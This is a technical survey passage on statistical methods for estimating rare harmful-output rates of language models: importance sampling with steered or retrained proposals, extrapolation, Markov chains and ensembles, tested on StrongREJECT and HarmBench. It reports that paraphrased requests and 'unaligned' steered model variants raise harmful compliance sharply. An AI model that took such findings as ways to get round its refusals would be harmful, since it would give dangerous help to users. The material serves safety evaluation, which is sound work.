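### Results for harmful requests, sycophancy and hallucination

The main test uses 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of prompts that a safe model should refuse. None contains a jailbreak, meaning wording designed to get round a refusal. The benchmark's judge, a small fine-tuned language model, scores each answer, and scores of 0.75 or 1 count as harmful. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to every prompt from each of five models to obtain reference rates.

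| Model | Prompts with a harmful answer when the model always picks the most probable token | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples | Prompts with none in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer prompts harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per prompt.

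Angell and colleagues then drew 1,000 answers per prompt from the chosen proposal, and most of the estimates were close to the reference rates. Overall, they report that importance sampling matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities on the order of 10⁻⁴.

Such an estimate is still rough. If the proposal reduces the number of samples needed at that rate by a factor of 10 to 20, then 500 samples are as precise as 5,000 to 10,000 plain ones, which would contain between half a failure and one failure on average. The coefficient of variation (CV) is then between 100% and 140%, and reducing it to 10% would take 50,000 to 100,000 samples from the proposal. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, a well-placed proposal reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of about 7,000 at a similar failure rate, so there may be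 considerable room for improvement. Yang and colleagues report much larger reductions for rarer events with proposals that change the model's weights.

To test whether the search picks a good combination, Angell and colleagues compared the chosen proposal with others at various steering strengths, using 500 samples each. The chosen proposal had the lowest mean squared error for every model. However, mean squared error depends almost entirely on prompts with a high query risk, because an estimate that is 50% off contributes a million times as much squared error at a risk of 10⁻¹ as at a risk of 10⁻⁴.

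They also tested the method on prompts that do not ask for anything harmful, measuring sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). For each trait they used 20 leading prompts, such as a question about the mating habits of the nonexistent Pacific Tree Octopus. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50. They required coherence because strong steering can produce nonsense. In these tests, the search had a fourth setting, the layer at which to steer.

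On both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait. The tests needed leading prompts because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing either trait, so 10,000 samples would give no useful reference. The tests therefore do not show how well the method works on ordinary traffic.

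### What 10,000 reference samples can check

If 10 of 10,000 reference answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. If only one is harmful, it runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, more than a 200-fold range. The estimates near 10⁻⁴ may agree with the reference rates on average, but 10,000 answers are hardly enough to confirm any one of them.

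Angell and colleagues left out prompts with no harmful answers in the reference sample. Based on the percentages in the table above, this removes about a quarter of the prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and more than four fifths for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison therefore provides the least evidence about the models that refuse most reliably, where the method would be most useful.

The exclusion also distorts the comparison for the prompts that remain. At a true risk of 10⁻⁵, about one prompt in ten will have a harmful answer among 10,000 samples, and its reference rate will be at least 10⁻⁴. An exact importance sampling estimate for that prompt would look at least ten times too low. The comparison also leaves out large overestimates for prompts with no harmful reference answers.

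The comparison of sample sizes uses the logarithm of the ratio between each estimate and the reference. This is undefined when the estimate is zero, so Angell and colleagues raise any estimate below 10⁻⁶ to that floor. For a prompt with a risk of 10⁻³, plain sampling with 500 answers returns zero about 61% of the time, and each zero counts as a 1,000-fold error. With a floor of 10⁻⁴, it would count as a tenfold error. The size of the reported advantage over plain sampling therefore depends partly on the floor.

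For one StrongREJECT prompt, Angell and colleagues report a query risk of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. If that estimate is right, 10,000 answers would almost certainly include no harmful ones, so the comparison would have excluded the prompt. Checking the estimate by plain sampling with a CV of 10% would take about 20 trillion answers.

The true risk is probably at least 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, because an unbiased estimate that cannot be negative has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times the true value. Unbiasedness gives no comparable upper limit, because most runs may underestimate the risk while a few greatly overestimate it. The estimate is this small because every harmful answer in the sample had a tiny weight, which means the proposal produced harmful answers that the original model almost never would. The original model may give other kinds of harmful answers that the sample missed. A reference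 sample with no failures would put the upper limit at about 3 × 10⁻⁴, more than a billion times the lower limit.

### How far mixing limits the weights

For each steered token, the proposal's probability is at least αfᵢ, so the token contributes a factor of at most 1/α to the weight. Over t steered tokens the limit is

w(x) ≤ (1/α)ᵗ

If each token is drawn from a mixture that gives the original model a share α, the weight is at most α⁻ᵗ after t steered tokens. For 20 tokens, this limit is about a million with α = 0.5 and 10²⁰ with α = 0.1. A defensive mixture that draws 10% of complete answers from the original model limits the weight to 10, however long the answer is. The token-by-token limit is higher because all t opening tokens come from the original model with a probability of only αᵗ. Lowering this limit to 10 for 20 tokens would require an α of about 0.89, which leaves steering with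 an 11% share of each token.

In practice, weights rarely come near the limit, because the steered copy would have to give almost no probability to every token in the opening. But a few tokens with such low probability can still make a weight large. In one harmful answer that Angell and colleagues print, Llama-3.1-8B warns that making a fake passport is illegal and then begins to explain the steps. If steering makes such warnings uncommon, the steered copy will seldom produce answers like this one, and those it does produce will have large weights.

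Liu and colleagues derive a bound that shows how much this kind of under-coverage costs. If some group of failures accounts for a share ρ of the failure probability, and the proposal produces that group with probability η, then

N × CV² ≥ ρ²/η − 1

Suppose half of a model's harmful answers open with a warning, and the proposal produces such an answer once in 10,000 samples. With 500 samples, the estimate's coefficient of variation is at least 224%. About 95% of runs contain no harmful answer with a warning, and those runs typically estimate only the other half of the risk.

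The bound also matters when a developer changes the definition of harm after sampling. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small model that writes children's stories, counting a story as a failure if its toxicity score passed a threshold. With the code from Angell and colleagues, the average estimate was 3% off. They then lowered the threshold, which made failures 6.6 times as common, and reused the samples. The new estimate was 58% too low. A proposal chosen to produce the worst answers may rarely produce the milder ones that a wider definition adds.

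Adding a defensive mixture over whole answers would be easy, because the tester already computes each answer's probability under both the original model and the proposal. It would also make an estimate of zero more informative. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate was exactly zero on the prompt where Phi-4's was 5.0 × 10⁻¹². If 500 samples from a proposal with a 10% defensive share contain no harmful answers, the query risk is probably below 6%. This limit is ten times weaker than the one from 500 plain samples, but token-by-token mixing usually gives no useful limit.

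Longer outputs would make the problem worse, because each additional steered token multiplies the limit by another factor of 1/α. Angell and colleagues suggest, but did not test, extending the method to models that write out their reasoning before answering and to conversations with several turns. For reasoning models, the weight covers the reasoning as well as the answer. For conversations, the weight is a product over all the turns, and the tester also needs a simulated user to write the replies.

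### Tests by other researchers

Liu and colleagues ran the published code at its default settings, using Llama-3.1-8B and StrongREJECT prompts. They allowed 768 samples to tune the proposal and 256 to estimate the rate, and averaged five runs. The table gives three of their results.

| Topic of the prompt | Reference rate | Harmful share of the proposal's samples | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
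| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 1.79% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 2.13% | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% | 129% |

The chosen proposals produced harmful answers about as often as the original model, or less often, so they had almost none of the intended effect. Using all 1,024 samples per run for plain sampling would have given typical errors of about 9%, 7% and 28% over five runs.

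The test differs from the original in ways that probably hurt the method. Angell and colleagues tune once for a whole benchmark and then use 500 or 1,000 samples per prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues used three quarters of a small budget for tuning. The failures were also common enough for plain sampling to do well. Liu and colleagues tested the code as a competitor to their own method, without adjusting its settings. The results still show that the default search can choose a proposal that does not make failures more common. A tester can detect this immediately by comparing the proposal's hit rate with its estimate of the failure rate.

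A high hit rate does not guarantee an accurate estimate either. In the story-writing test, on a prompt with a failure rate of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, 45% of the proposal's samples were failures. The estimates still had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, three times the true rate, and about one run in nine returned zero. Each run used 10,240 samples for tuning and 4,096 for the estimate. By the binomial formula, 4,096 plain samples would give a standard deviation of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the proposal needed about half as many samples for the same accuracy, not counting those used for tuning. Using all 14,336 samples for plain sampling would reduce the standard deviation to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, lower than the proposal's. The proposal therefore saves samples only if the same tuning is shared across many prompts.

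Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, use extrapolation instead of importance weights. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a variant that refuses less, in varying proportions. For blends that comply with a harmful request fairly often, they measure the compliance rate and fit a straight line to its logarithm. They then extend the line to the original model to estimate its rate.

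The test of extrapolation used prompts from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 100,000 answers per prompt as a reference. Among prompts with no harmful answer in 100 tries, the method had to identify those with at least one in 100,000. It matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it also beat importance sampling. But the importance sampling in this test drew whole answers from the less restricted variant, with no mixing, switching or tuning, so the result does not show that extrapolation beats the tuned proposals of Angell and colleagues. The test also measures how well a method ranks prompts, and a method can rank them correctly even if all its estimates are ten times too high. If the line bends before it reaches the original model, more samples will not correct the error.

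### Harmless rewording can change the risk by orders of magnitude

Angell and colleagues used their estimates to study how much query risk depends on a request's exact wording. They asked another model, Grok-3, to paraphrase each StrongREJECT prompt 25 times, but did not ask it to make the paraphrases more effective. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four biosecurity prompts, which left 309 prompts and 7,725 paraphrases.

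Many paraphrases had a risk that differed from the original wording's by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated risk for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 with the most harmful of the 25 paraphrases. For Phi-4 it rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45.

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the increase, so Angell and colleagues checked it with new plain samples. For each of 100 prompts, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer.

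| Model | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

In a further check with 200 plain samples per paraphrase, excluding paraphrases with an estimate of zero, the share of harmful answers agreed well with the importance sampling estimates. The increase is therefore real, and the high estimates are broadly right. The exact size of the largest jumps is less certain because it depends on the estimates for the original wordings, which are too small to check with 100 plain samples. If the proposal missed most of the original wording's failures, the jump would look larger than it is.

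A low query risk for one wording therefore gives little assurance about the same request worded differently. If the estimate of 0.28 for one paraphrase is right, the average risk over all 25 is at least 1.1%, even if the other 24 never produce a harmful answer. That is more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. An estimate of the deployment rate has to cover the different wordings users choose, and a few of them may account for most of the harm.

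### Forecasting the worst of the unseen prompts

The paraphrases also served as a test of forecasting. Angell and colleagues put a random 30% of them, about 2,300, into an evaluation set and treated the other 70% as deployment traffic. From the evaluation set they estimated F(τ), the share of prompts whose query risk is at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of them has a risk above τ is

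1 − F(τ)ⁿ

These forecasts closely matched the results for the deployment set at several thresholds, but the random split makes the task fairly easy. With 25 paraphrases per request, an average of 7.5 go into the evaluation set, and the chance that none do is about 1 in 7,000, so nearly every "unseen" prompt is a paraphrase of a request already in the evaluation set. Keeping all the paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split would test whether the forecast extends to new requests. The results for the deployment set were also importance sampling estimates, so the forecasts could still match them if the proposal missed the same kinds of failure in both sets.

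The formula also cannot forecast a risk higher than any in the evaluation set. If none of 2,300 prompts has a risk above τ, then F(τ) = 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. Yet the true share of prompts with risks above τ could be as high as about 0.13%, and a batch of 1,000 would then have a 73% chance of containing at least one. Jones and colleagues extrapolate beyond the largest observed value by fitting a curve to the upper tail of the risks, a technique from extreme value theory. To avoid repeated sampling, they usually measure the probability of a specific harmful text instead of the full query risk. Angell and colleagues propose using their own estimates in the extrapolation, which would remove the need to choose a text but would still rely on the shape of the fitted tail.

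## Events as rare as one in a billion: low-dimensional tilts against retrained weights

The steered proposals of Angell and colleagues have only three settings, which makes them easy to fit but may keep them far from the ideal proposal q⋆. A larger family could come closer if the tester can fit it. Yang and colleagues compare families ranging from a fixed offset on the model's outputs to changes in its weights, using failures with known probabilities as low as one in a billion. Within the smaller families, they also compare cross-entropy search with gradient search.

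### Hitting the failures and covering them

Yang and colleagues split the variance of an importance sampling estimate into two parts. Let r be the hit rate, and let q_F be the proposal conditioned on failure. Then

N × CV² = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r

where χ² is the average of (q⋆(x)/q_F(x) − 1)² over failures x drawn from the proposal. The first term depends only on how often the proposal's samples fail. The second measures how unevenly the proposal covers the failures, and it is zero if the proposal raises the probability of every failure by the same factor.

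In the one-dimensional Gaussian example with a proposal centred at 4, the two terms are 1 and 3.5, so uneven coverage already adds more to the total than the misses do. In the story-writing test by Liu and colleagues, the hit rate of 45% makes the first term about 1.2, but the spread of the estimates implies a total of about 37,000, so a higher hit rate would hardly have reduced it.

Uneven coverage is hard to detect from the samples. Suppose a model's harmful answers come in two wordings, one with 10% of the failure probability and the other with 90%. Half of the proposal's samples fail, but only one failure in 10,000 has the second wording. Then χ² is about 8,100. A batch of 128 samples contains about 64 failures, and in more than 99% of batches they all have the first wording. If those failures have similar weights, coverage looks nearly perfect, but the estimate is about ten times too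 low.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to write secure code and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. For one function, direct sampling gave a failure rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Two importance sampling estimates were 77 and 63 times too low, and the second used a proposal chosen by the cross-entropy method. Both had narrow 95% confidence intervals, with upper ends at least 38 times below the directly sampled rate. None of the failing programs in the reference sample had appeared among the failures sampled from the altered model.

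### Three families and a gradient search

The logit offset in Yang and colleagues' comparison has one number for each token in the vocabulary and adds it to that token's logit at every step, which multiplies the token's odds by the same factor in every context. The activation offset adds a single vector to the model's activations after every layer and at every position. Its effect can vary with the context because later layers process the shifted activations together with the text. The largest family changes the weights through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix.

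For GPT-2 Small, the logit offset has 50,257 parameters, the activation offset has 768, and LoRA has more than either. All three are much larger than the four-dimensional subspace for the steel plate or the three settings of Angell and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues fit these families by a gradient search called Iterative Unalignment. When a failure means that the answer contains a particular token, the search signal, or surrogate, is the log probability that the proposal gives to that token, averaged over the positions in the answer. The model assigns this probability at every step whether or not it draws the token, so the search can start without any failures. Each round has four steps:

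1. Draw 128 answers from the current proposal.
2. Compute the surrogate for each answer, and a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the proposal's next-token distribution to the original model's, summed over positions.
3. Move the parameters along the gradient of the surrogate minus λ times the penalty.
4. Raise λ if the importance weights have become too uneven, and lower it if they are more even than necessary.

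After 300 rounds, they fix the proposal and draw new answers for the estimate. Adjusting λ matters because no fixed value works well throughout. The proposal collapses onto a few easily found failures if λ is too small, and many batches contain no failures if it is too large.

Yang and colleagues chose this penalty over χ² because a batch can measure it reliably. In the example with two wordings, KL(q_F‖q⋆) is 2.301, and a typical batch would give nearly the same value if q⋆ were known. But the divergence would be 2.303 if the proposal never produced the second wording, so it barely distinguishes poor coverage of that wording from none. They acknowledge that the penalty cannot recover failures that the surrogate overlooks. They therefore want a surrogate that scores every kind of failure highly, even if it also scores many harmless answers highly. For an agent that gains extra permissions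 and then deletes data, rewarding the delete command alone might be enough.

### Failures with known probabilities

The comparison covers 319 combinations of model, answer length and failure. In 246 of them, the answer fails if it contains a particular token. Most use GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, with answers of 10, 30 or 50 tokens to the prompt "Once upon a time". The others use a version of Google's Gemma-2 that has about 2.6 billion parameters, with answers of 10 tokens.

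For token failures, the true probability can be estimated efficiently because the original model gives the exact probability of drawing the target token at each step. Adding these probabilities over the steps before the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate, and every answer contributes to the estimate for every token. With 1,024,000 answers, the standard error for the rarest Gemma-2 token, which has a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, was 1.3%. Counting occurrences would take about 10¹¹ answers to reach a standard error of 10%.

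These failures are checkable proxies for harms that a judge would have to recognise. Many of the rarest targets are odd vocabulary entries such as "ActionCode" and "RandomRedditor", which GPT-2 Small almost never writes. The surrogate also closely matches the failure. The results therefore show how well each search builds a proposal when it has an excellent signal, but not whether such a signal exists for harmful advice or a destructive action.

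Yang and colleagues measure accuracy by the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(p̂/p)| over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, and an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. They avoid squared error because underestimates can score well on it. In one of their tests, the largest improvement in squared error came from a token whose probability the method consistently underestimated.

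### Results with retrained weights

The table shows what it took to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, for GPT-2 Small tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Each row gives a geometric mean over ten tokens, and the proposal's computing time includes training it.

| Tokens per answer | Samples, plain | Samples, proposal | GPU time, plain | GPU time, proposal | Saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
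| 10 | 87 million | 349 | 4.7 days | 4 minutes | 1,750-fold |
| 30 | 77 million | 255 | 12 days | 11 minutes | 1,660-fold |
| 50 | 92 million | 1,103 | 25 days | 37 minutes | 949-fold |

The saving stayed above 800-fold at all three lengths when Yang and colleagues tightened the accuracy requirement to a factor of about three. They did not test stricter requirements, because the comparison with plain sampling would have taken too much compute.

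Small samples give only a rough estimate. For the 60 GPT-2 Small tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 samples from the trained proposal gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 15. If such an estimate were 10⁻⁸, the true rate could plausibly lie between 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling with 128 samples would almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

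For 10-token answers in the same probability range, Gemma-2 needed 1,445 samples from the proposal, compared with 349 for GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary of 256,000 tokens may be partly responsible.

The gains were smaller still for failures that require several tokens. One failure required "the", "was" and "connect" to appear in that order, with gaps allowed, and had a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. The proposal needed 1,152 samples, compared with 2.4 million for plain sampling, but the speedup was only 35-fold after including training time. When the three words could appear in any order, the probability rose to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ and the speedup fell to 11-fold, since the proposal had to cover six orderings.

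In these tests with several tokens, training reduced the total compute needed to estimate a failure probability within a factor of ten only when that probability was below roughly 4 × 10⁻⁵. For an ordered sequence with a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻³, the estimate took about 59 times as much compute with training as without it.

Yang and colleagues also tested a profanity classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each token. At its strictest threshold, the failure probability for GPT-2 Small was 8.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the proposal needed 64 samples, compared with 34,858 for plain sampling. But by their published timings, training a proposal takes about as long as generating 46,000 answers with plain sampling, so the method was probably no faster overall.

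### Cross-entropy search against gradient search

Gradient search also worked in the smaller families, though less well. On 50-token answers from GPT-2 Small, the logit and activation offsets lost more of their advantage than the retrained weights did as the accuracy requirement tightened. In the profanity test on Gemma-2, the logit offset did worse than plain sampling at the stricter requirements. A fixed offset apparently distorts the rest of the text if it makes the token common in every context where the original model might write it.

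The choice of search made a larger difference. With the same two offsets, cross-entropy search gave no measurable gain over plain sampling on 50-token answers, but it gave substantial gains on 10-token answers at some accuracy levels. In the profanity test with 50-token answers, cross-entropy search needed more samples than plain sampling.

This cross-entropy search was the optimisation variant, which leaves out importance weights. In each round it draws 128 random offset vectors around the current mean, generates one answer with each, keeps the 30% of vectors with the highest scores and moves the mean halfway towards the average of those vectors. The score is graded, using the same token log probability that guides the gradient search, so the lack of a graded score cannot explain the poor results.

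Dimension probably explains part of them. Suppose only one direction in the space of offsets affects the score, and measure distances in standard deviations of the random vectors. Keeping the top 30% then moves the average by at most 1.16 in the useful direction. Averaging only 38 vectors also adds a random error of length about 4.5 in 768 dimensions and 36 in 50,257. These errors partly cancel over 300 rounds, but for the logit offset their accumulated length would still exceed the progress in the useful direction. A gradient, by contrast, gives a slope for every parameter at once.

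The comparison does not isolate the effect of gradients, because only the gradient search had the KL penalty, while cross-entropy search stopped early if the weights of the failures became too uneven. The comparison also provides little evidence about families with only a few parameters, where the random error would be much smaller.

Yang and colleagues also retrained the model's weights using the classical version, which has importance weights. The table compares its hit rates with those of Iterative Unalignment for 10-token answers from GPT-2 Small.

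| Target token | True probability | Hit rate, weighted cross-entropy | Hit rate, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 64 in 64,000 | 62% |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 64,000 | 17% |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 64,000 | 31% |

The gradient search's probability estimates for these tokens were all within 36% of the true values. The cross-entropy proposals hardly differed from the original model, probably because the cross-entropy method makes the elite samples more probable, and almost none of the elite answers contained the target token. Fitting a proposal to those answers favours contexts in which the token is slightly more likely, but it does not directly raise the token's probability. On the real line, by contrast, moving a Gaussian towards the elite samples also makes points beyond them more likely.

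Yang and colleagues ran this version once per token. It took one gradient step per round, whereas the standard algorithm refits the proposal completely. They report that classical formulations in general either left the failures too rare or collapsed onto a narrow subset of them. The weighted search never produced a token with a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ in 45,056 training answers with the activation offset or in 98,304 with the logit offset.

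### Sampling without a fitted proposal

A Markov chain can sample from a tilted distribution without a proposal model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) multiply each answer's original probability by exp(−λφ), where φ is the answer's score and λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt. At each step of the chain, they cut the current answer at a random position, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new answer according to its score. They then combine the samples from many values of λ and solve for the unknown normalising constants. The method needs only the model's answers, so it could work on a commercial model whose token probabilities are private.

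Dorman and colleagues applied the method to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, using about 7 million answers to estimate how often its text would be unusually hard to read. In a conference talk, they reported probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴. They described this as a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling, which could reach roughly one in a million with a similar number of answers. There is no independent reference at 10⁻¹⁴ to check the estimates against, and they found that doubling the length of the chains changed some of the rarest estimates by nearly their full value.

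Yang and colleagues tested the chains on five of their token failures with, by their accounting, 1.38 times the computing budget of their own method. The chains gave good estimates for the two most common tokens but never produced the other three, which all had probabilities below 2 × 10⁻⁶. The tilt may have been too weak, and they did not tune it for each failure. They applied λ with magnitudes up to 1 to the average log probability of the target, so an answer with an average 5 units higher would count at most about 150 times as much.

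Weighted ensembles leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues start many answers with equal weights and pause them at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they group the partial answers into bins, resample so that each bin has about the same number of answers, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them. A promising but uncommon opening therefore gets more continuations, each with a smaller weight. The estimate is the total weight of the failures, and it is unbiased however the bins are chosen.

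The gains were small. At a failure rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the best binning rule in their main comparison was as accurate as plain sampling with 2.16 times as many samples. This rule grouped early openings by the model's internal activations and later ones by the toxicity score. Using the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, because a short opening often shows no sign of toxicity yet. On the three harmful requests that Liu and colleagues also used to test the code from Angell and colleagues, the ensemble's average estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, which was no better overall than plain sampling with the same budget.

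The ensemble does have an advantage when the definition of failure changes. In the test with a lowered toxicity threshold, the ensembles that began with internal activations were off by 1% to 2%, while the code from Angell and colleagues was off by 58%.

Resampling can also reduce diversity. Yang and colleagues tried a related method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which uses a two-token lookahead to copy the openings most likely to lead to the target. On ten tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it averaged 0.87 times the efficiency of plain sampling because most of the samples shared a few openings.

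### Extrapolating along one parameter

Pernice and Aranguri's straight-line extrapolation does not need to cover the original model's failures, but they tested only how well it ranks prompts. Reichherzer and colleagues tested a similar extrapolation against direct counts. They start from an earlier version of the model and reverse the effect of fine-tuning. To do this, they multiply each token's probability by the ratio of its probability under the earlier model to its probability under the fine-tuned model, raised to the power α. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0 gives the earlier one, and larger values should make the failure more common.

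They need judged samples at only one value of α, because the failures in that batch also give the slope of the line:

d ln P(α)/dα = average of d ln p_α(x)/dα over failures x drawn at α

Here P(α) is the failure rate and p_α(x) is the probability of answer x. The two models' token probabilities are enough to calculate the derivative for each failure. The identity is exact at the sampled value of α, but extending the line to the target assumes that the slope stays constant.

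On 41 code-writing targets with failure rates down to about 10⁻⁵, 37 of the extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues compared extrapolation with importance sampling along the same path, using the cross-entropy method to choose α, the proposal family's only parameter. Importance sampling worked well when the failures took a single form. On short expressions, its typical error was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but it needed about four times as many judged answers.

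On complete functions, which can fail in several ways, the two methods had similar typical errors, at 1.42 and 1.39. But the importance sampling estimates averaged about half the direct count and included the one that was 63 times too low. Extrapolation was only 31% off in that case. Its worst estimate was about eight times too low, with a 95% interval that also missed the direct count.

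## A prompt distribution biased along a few coordinates: the design worked out

The methods for fixed prompts estimate query risk, but a deployment rate averages query risk over all the prompts users send. To estimate that rate efficiently, a developer needs to sample more of the prompts likely to produce harmful outputs. As in the steel plate example, the developer could do this by changing the distribution along a few coordinates and leaving the rest nominal.

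No published study appears to do this with prompts from real traffic. Kim and colleagues come closest with their mathematics templates, but their nominal distribution is uniform over synthetic variants. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests, as future work, oversampling the conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the bias, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

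### What the coordinates could be

A language model converts each token into a vector called an embedding. In GPT-2 Small an embedding has 768 numbers, so a 40-token prompt is a point in 30,720 dimensions. The model also accepts vectors that match no token, known as soft prompts, so it can be run at any point in this space, as the plate model can in its input space. Real prompts, however, are isolated points, and a Gaussian proposal would almost surely never land on one. The importance weight is also undefined, because deployment traffic has no density in this space. Users can't type soft prompts, so a failure on one is weak evidence about deployment. No published work seems to apply importance sampling to soft prompts.

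A second option is a prompt generator, a program that turns random numbers (latents) into text. The designer chooses the distribution of the latents, so the weight is a ratio of two known densities. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) samples this way outside language, in the latent space of a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns simple noise into realistic data.

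The nearest equivalent for prompts is RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It draws 200 independent standard Gaussian variables and maps them to 40 points in the embedding space of a small surrogate model. It then replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the resulting text to the model under test. RareTrap estimates probabilities by subset simulation, but the cross-entropy method could use the same variables, since they are Gaussian and response length provides a graded score.

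The resulting rates depend heavily on which surrogate model generates the prompts. For an Nvidia model with 9 billion parameters, the probability of one failure, a response of at least 20,000 tokens, was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. The prompts are also unlike ordinary traffic. When the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* accordingly describes its probabilities as controlled reference measures, useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often users will see a failure.

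The third option is to label logged prompts by topic, language, type of user or a combination of these, and change only how often each label appears.

| Coordinates | Is the deployment distribution known? | Can the tester compute weights? | Are the samples real prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions in embedding space | Only as isolated points | No | No |
| Latents of a prompt generator | No, the generator's distribution replaces it | Yes, relative to the generator | They are text, but not text from users |
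| Labels on logged prompts | Yes for past traffic, by counting | Yes | Yes |

A developer can use embedding directions if they serve as labels for logged prompts. The developer computes an embedding for every logged prompt, projects it onto a few directions and divides the results into bins. Every sample drawn from a bin is a real prompt, and the developer can calculate each bin's nominal share from the log.

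### Changing only the labels

Let u be a prompt's label and f(u) its share of the traffic. The procedure is short:

1. Run a classifier over the log and count the share f(u) of each label.
2. Choose new shares q(u).
3. For each test, draw a label from q, pick a random logged conversation with that label, have the model write an answer, and judge it.
4. Weight each failure by f(u)/q(u) and average over all tests.

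Everything about the prompt other than its label keeps its nominal distribution and cancels from the weight, as the plate's 865 discarded coordinates do. So the developer doesn't need a formula for the probability of a prompt.

If the same classifier assigns the labels in steps 1 and 3, its mistakes make the labels less informative but do not bias the estimate. Errors in the counted shares do affect the estimate. A label that appears 1,000 times in a log of a million conversations has a share known to within about 3% of its value.

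A small log can be a more serious limit. OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.4 traffic held about 700,000 conversations, so a label with a share of one in 1,000 would cover about 700 of them. If a test needs 9,900 answers for that label, the model has to answer each conversation about 14 times. This doesn't reduce accuracy if every conversation has the same query risk. But if the label's failure rate is 1% because the model always fails on one conversation in 100, the log contains about seven such conversations, and the estimate's coefficient of variation (CV) stays near 38% however many answers the model writes. Real traffic may be closer to the second case, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change query risk by orders of magnitude. The remedy is to run the classifier over a much larger log, which takes little compute compared with generating and judging answers.

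### Cross-entropy and least variance give different answers

Let m(u) be the failure rate among prompts with label u, so that p = Σ f(u) m(u). The cross-entropy method maximises

Σ f(u) m(u) ln q(u)

and with no restriction on the shares the solution is

q(u) = f(u) m(u)/p

This is the distribution of labels among failures. Its KL divergence from the full failure distribution is the average of ln(1/m(u)) over failures, the same expression as for the plate's kept coordinates. For the plate, the divergence was close to zero because a few coordinates nearly determined whether it failed. A topic or a language rarely determines whether a model fails, so m(u) is small and the divergence is large.

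The variance of the estimate depends on q through

N × CV² = (1/p²) Σ f(u)² m(u)/q(u) − 1

which is smallest when q(u) is proportional to f(u)√m(u). Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, prove the general result for simulators whose output is random even when the input is fixed. The square root appears because the uncertainty in a measured failure rate grows with the square root of that rate. A label that fails 100 times as often therefore deserves ten times the sampling effort per unit of traffic.

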